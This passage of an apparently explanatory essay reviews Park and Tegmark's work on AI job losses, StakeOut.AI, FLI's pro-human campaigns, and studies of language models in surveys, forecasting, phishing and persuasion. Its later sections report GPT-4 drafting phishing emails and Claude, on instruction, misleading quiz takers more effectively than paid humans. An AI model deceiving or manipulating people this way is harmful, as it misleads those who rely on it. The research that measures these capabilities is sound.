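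The job losses are concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, so the paper's concern about commercial artists was justified. But the losses have not grown steadily. Lichtenberg noted that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October. The builders also don't fit neatly into the two-camp model, because they earn their living from AI's expansion now but could lose work to it later.

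AI could still cause large job losses, even if these figures seem to support people who chose in 2023 to wait and see. A Goldman economist estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the transition, and found that automation displaces the most workers in recessions. Routine jobs fell in steps during past downturns and did not come back. If that happens again, layoff figures will look reassuring until shortly before the losses begin, and Park and Tegmark expect people to be complacent in that situation.

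Still, 9% is far from a majority. If the other 91% keep their jobs and bargaining power, many of them have little to gain personally, and under the model their refusal would not be a mistake. The paper's larger claim depends on AI outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Job figures from before such systems are widely used are weak evidence of what would happen afterward.

### StakeOut.AI

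Park tried to put these ideas into practice through StakeOut.AI, a nonprofit he founded with two others, including Harry Luk, who came from online marketing. It wanted to build a "united front" by bringing journalists, governments and the public the stories of people whom AI had already harmed, such as artists whose work companies had used to train AI and women whose likenesses had appeared in fake pornography. In the paper's terms, these stories were meant to make future victims less naive.

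Park and Luk wanted AI companies to slow down and put safety ahead of new capabilities, under laws that would make AI assist workers instead of replacing them. Their demands were broader than the rules Park's survey proposed for deceptive systems. They were sceptical of responsible scaling policies, in which companies set their own conditions for developing more capable models.

The first achievement StakeOut.AI listed was its research for a scorecard comparing proposals for governing AI. FLI published the scorecard in *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), just before the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in the UK, and StakeOut.AI reported that Tegmark presented it there. The same document set out FLI's own proposed safety standards, so its comparison of other proposals was hardly neutral.

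The group also held a webinar to warn Hollywood actors about the threat to their jobs, circulated petitions and open letters, and sent comments to several US agencies, including the Copyright Office and the White House budget office. The Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence Study* drew more than 10,000 comments, so the effect of any single one would be very hard to trace. Park discussed this work, the EU's AI Act, and the divide-and-conquer paper on the podcast Into AI Safety.

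StakeOut.AI wanted unity but turned many people away. When it introduced itself to effective altruists, a community that funds much AI safety work, it said its movement was not for several kinds of people, including anyone who insisted that the only way to prevent extinction was to work on technical safety while continuing to advance AI. One reader replied with a vote of no confidence and warned that grassroots campaigning could backfire. The founders said that many people supported them privately, but that some feared for their careers if they did so publicly. In the model, the supporters with this fear are members with a high *c*, and StakeOut.AI's approach did nothing to lower it.

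StakeOut.AI closed in late February 2024 because no grantmaker would fund it, according to Into AI Safety. The founders had offered no estimate of its cost-effectiveness and apologised for that, knowing their audience would expect one.

### FLI's "pro-human" campaigns

In 2026 FLI began campaigning on a much larger scale, in similar language. It launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina that could cost up to $8 million. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, quotes FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that AI is "already erasing human jobs". Meanwhile, The National (2026) reported that the White House wanted to weaken local AI laws because it considered them a burden on technology companies.

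In March 2026, a coalition that FLI helped to promote issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of 33 principles. Its signatories reject a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decisions. The phrase "pro-human movement" appears in both FLI's campaign and the 2023 paper. This is not surprising, since Tegmark co-wrote the paper and helps to lead FLI. There is no evidence that the paper caused the campaigns.

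The list of supporters is broad. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, names SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, evangelical leaders, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also signed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two opposed camps. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, added a statement refusing to concede that AI adoption is inevitable, which Park and Tegmark would call a rejection of defeatism.

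The paper is mainly about livelihoods and the power that depends on them, but many of these groups joined for other reasons, such as protecting children or religious life. That may make the coalition easier to assemble. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An organisation mainly worried about extinction therefore has good reason to campaign on other issues.

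FLI's polling also found wide support. In its *New Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely US voters, 80% preferred keeping humans in charge with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The survey asked people to choose between opposing statements, which left little room for anyone who wanted some of each. Agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice, and signing a declaration requires very little from most people. More than 650 leaders and advocates came to Washington for FLI's one-day Pro-Human Assembly in 2026, which required somewhat more, but still far less than the writers gave up in their 146 days on strike.

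## How do language models compare with people at forecasting, answering surveys and persuading?

Park and Tegmark's warning depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people. Between 2023 and 2025, Park also worked on six experiments in which language models answered psychology surveys, predicted events, wrote phishing emails or tried to persuade someone in a chat. Philipp Schoenegger, then at the London School of Economics, was lead or joint lead author of five of them.

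Three of the six studies began before autumn 2023, when fellowship appointments were due to start. The survey study came out in February, the phishing study was under way by March, and the first forecasting tournament opened in July.

### A thousand runs of GPT-3.5

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) asked whether a language model could stand in for human volunteers in social science. Park was joint first author of the preprint, originally titled *Artificial intelligence in psychology research*. The team gave GPT-3.5 14 of the 28 psychology studies that the Many Labs 2 project had repeated on thousands of people, running each about 1,000 times. They left out the rest because those studies relied on things like pictures or comparisons between countries.

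GPT-3.5's default setting adds some randomness, so its answers could vary between runs. They varied enough to analyse in eight studies, and GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding in three of them (37.5%). The human volunteers in Many Labs 2 had reproduced four, but a difference of one study means very little.

The individual results are stronger evidence against replacing people. GPT-3.5's results matched the human replication in only three of the eight studies, and even then the effect size could be far off. Both people and GPT-3.5 judged an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, but the effect was about twelve times as large for GPT-3.5. In another study, people thought a teacher was more likely to call on them if they had not prepared for class, while GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the opposite answer.

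The other six studies failed because at least 99% of the runs unexpectedly gave the same answer to a central question, which left no differences to compare. For example, all 520 runs chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50, whereas people in Many Labs 2 split almost evenly. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because GPT-3.5 treated matters of taste or morality as if they had one right answer.

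Some of these answers depended on the order of the options. On a seven-point scale of political orientation, GPT-3.5 chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the order, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3%. It had picked the last option both times, so neither result reveals its politics. Six of the nine near-uniform answers persisted when the order changed.

The team also found that GPT-3.5's moral judgements leaned right, even in runs where it had chosen "strongly liberal". This may be because of the questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much five kinds of moral concern matter. Liberals tend to give high ratings to harm and fairness, while conservatives also care about authority, purity and loyalty to the group. A model that rates most things as important will therefore look fairly conservative, even if it wouldn't on other questionnaires.

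### From one model to diversity of thought

Park and colleagues worry that a future led by AI could have less diversity of thought, but their evidence falls far short of showing this. A thousand runs of one model are more like one person answering the same question a thousand times than like a thousand people, so the uniformity of its answers is less surprising than the comparison with a human sample makes it look.

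The team tried to deal with this by telling GPT-3.5 to answer as people of different ages, races, religions and levels of education. In all 982 runs, the model still answered that it was wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. The test was sensible, but it covered only one question, and 83% of the people in Many Labs 2 had given the same answer. The question about the film star's kiss would have been a harder test.

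The worry also depends on other models giving the same answers. The team acknowledge that their results may apply only to GPT-3.5, and cite research that found a version of ChatGPT to be left-libertarian. If models disagree, a society that uses several of them will keep some variety. The worry is more serious if most people rely on one or two models, or if companies train their models on similar text and the models end up with the same biases. Park's forecasting studies later produced some evidence on this.

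### GPT-4 enters a tournament

Forecasting is a good test of a language model because nobody knows the answers yet, so they cannot be in its training data. Researchers often grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score:

B = (f − o)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

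Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a tournament that ran from July to October 2023 on Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict events. The tournament included 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India would land a rover on the Moon. GPT-4's average Brier score, a measure of error where lower is better, was 0.20, and the human crowd's median forecast averaged 0.07. A forecaster who always gave the true outcome a 55% chance would score about 0.20, and one who always gave it 74% would score about 0.07.

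GPT-4's accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of answering 50% every time, even though the researchers had included the crowd's forecast in the background information for some questions. The main limits are the small number of questions and the comparison of a single model with the combined judgement of many people.

### The silicon crowd

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite, Park and a fourth author made the comparison more even by pooling forecasts from twelve models. They asked each model 31 yes-or-no questions from the next Metaculus tournament, three times each, and used the median of all the answers. The human crowd came from a tournament with 925 forecasters.

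| Average Brier score | First study, 23 questions | Second study, 31 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Twelve models pooled | not tested | 0.20 |
| Human crowd | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first study concluded that GPT-4 was much worse than the human crowd, and the second that pooled models could rival the crowd. But the AI score was 0.20 in both studies, while the human score worsened from 0.07 to 0.19. The tournaments used different questions, and the second set was probably harder for people, so the smaller gap is not evidence that pooling helped.

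Pooling did seem to make the forecasts steadier. GPT-4's score of 0.20 in the first study was not statistically better than guessing, but the pool's score of 0.20 was. The pool's scores varied less from question to question, and it was tested on more questions. It also beat nine of the twelve models, which would be useful to someone who didn't know which model to trust. But GPT-4 was already known to be one of the strongest models available, and anyone who had used it alone would have scored 0.15.

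The claim that the pool equalled people is also quite loose. Failing to find a difference does not prove that two groups are equal, so Schoenegger and colleagues added an unplanned test that counted any gap below 0.081 as equivalent. The team acknowledge that this margin is wide. It is larger than the 0.06 by which the human crowd beat a constant forecast of 50%, so the test can't establish much.

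A pool works best when its members make different mistakes, which cancel out. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a crowd often has a modest advantage over a randomly picked member. The twelve models came from companies in six countries, but most leaned towards "yes". Their forecasts averaged 57%, while only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. This shared bias gives some support to Park's worry about diversity.

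The team also gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's forecasts and let them revise their own. GPT-4 improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2 from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging the human and machine forecasts did slightly better, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, so neither model was especially good at weighting the crowd's forecasts against its own.

### Good and bad advice

Schoenegger, Park and three colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, studied people who forecast with a model's help. In November 2023, 991 people predicted six numbers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult a version of GPT-4-Turbo instructed to follow the methods of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. A second group had a version instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar things had happened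 before. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

The team measured error as the distance between each prediction and the true number, not as a Brier score. People with the good assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and those with the deliberately poor assistant had 28% less.

That result is strange because the poor assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. Its forecast for migrants was almost six times the true figure. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, explains much of the result. Many participants seem to have confused this with Bitcoin's price and entered numbers that were far too small. The poor assistant's users gave much larger numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The team dropped the question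 only after seeing the data, so a new trial is needed to confirm this ranking.

Even then, the poor assistant helped, perhaps by giving people a rough idea of how large the answer should be. Few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, and an estimate that is 46% too high could still be better than a guess. The trial can't confirm this explanation, because the control group's model differed both in ability and in how readily it gave numbers. Nobody worked without a model, so the trial also can't show that people forecast better with an assistant than on their own.

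Schoenegger and colleagues also checked whether the assistants made people's forecasts too similar for the crowd to benefit from pooling them, and found no consistent harm. But without the Bitcoin question, the poor assistant's users had lower error than the control group individually and higher error when their forecasts were combined (0.28 against 0.15). This is the kind of loss that Park's survey paper warned about. Bad advice can help each person a little and still damage the group's judgement, because shared errors do not cancel out. With six questions and an unplanned analysis, this is only weak evidence.

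### Forecasting with later systems

All three forecasting studies used models from 2023, so their scores are poor evidence of how well AI forecasts now. One early way to improve those scores was to give a model access to the news. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the web before forecasting and came close to the accuracy of a human crowd, according to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*.

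Better instructions alone seem to help much less. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which Park did not co-author, compared 37 prompts with a plain request on four models. No prompt improved accuracy significantly, and two made it worse. Telling a model to act as a superforecaster, as Park's studies had done, changed the average Brier score by only 0.001.

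In 2023, Schoenegger and Park found GPT-4's poor forecasting somewhat reassuring. An AI system needs to predict the consequences of its actions to pursue a long-term plan against human interests, so they thought that threat was less likely at the time, though they warned against complacency. A result from 2023 is no longer reassuring, although predicting an election or a share price is still much easier than carrying out a plan over several years.

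### Phishing emails

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could write emails that trick people into clicking a link. *IEEE Access* published the study in 2024, with Park as the last of five authors. The 112 participants came from one university and had signed up to receive marketing emails, but did not know that the researchers would track their clicks. The team randomly divided them into four groups and sent each group a different email about a coffee-shop gift card.

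| How the researchers got the email | Clicked, out of everyone | Clicked, leaving out people who never responded |
|---|---|---|
| Took an existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| Used GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Wrote it by hand, following expert rules | 69% | 79% |
| Combined GPT-4 with the expert rules | 43% | 81% |

The handwritten email had a much higher click rate than the one GPT-4 wrote alone. Whether the combined version matched the handwritten one depends on the column. The second column leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered a later survey, on the assumption that they rarely check their email. This can only raise the click rate, because everyone who clicked stays in, and it removes nearly half the group that received the combined email.

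A bigger problem is that each group had about 28 people and received only one email. The study thus compares four particular emails and is weak evidence about the four methods in general. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), models improved significantly over the following year and no longer needed human help to match experts.

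### Claude against paid persuaders

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Park was 32nd of 40 authors, so it is unclear what he contributed. In February 2025, 1,242 people in the United States took part in an online quiz. Some answered ten two-choice questions alone. Others chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

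People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78.0% with a human and 82.4% with Claude. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, it fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude. Claude was better at both helping and misleading people. The researchers told Claude to mislead people, so this is evidence that it can do so and that its safety training did not prevent it, rather than evidence of the learned deception in Park's survey.

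Claude was compared with ordinary members of an online panel, who were not skilled persuaders even with the bonus. A good teacher or salesperson might have done much better. The panel members wrote about 14 words per question and Claude wrote about 70, but the length of Claude's messages did not clearly explain its advantage. Among the features the team examined together, only words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", accounted for a significant part of it.

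Claude's lead in how often people chose the answer it argued for also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each further question. Most of the decline came when Claude was arguing for wrong answers, so people may have been learning to distrust it. The quiz had ten questions, which is too few to tell whether the lead would have disappeared.

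In a later version of the paper, Schoenegger and colleagues added a second model, DeepSeek v3, and changed the title to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers. The human results came from the first experiment, so this comparison was not randomised.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), a statistical review of earlier experiments, found that some models were at least as persuasive as people while others were less so, and that context explained much of the variation. Newer models may well be more persuasive than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024. But quiz takers have little reason to defend a guess about who first swam the English Channel, so a model that can change their answers may be much less able to change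 their political views.
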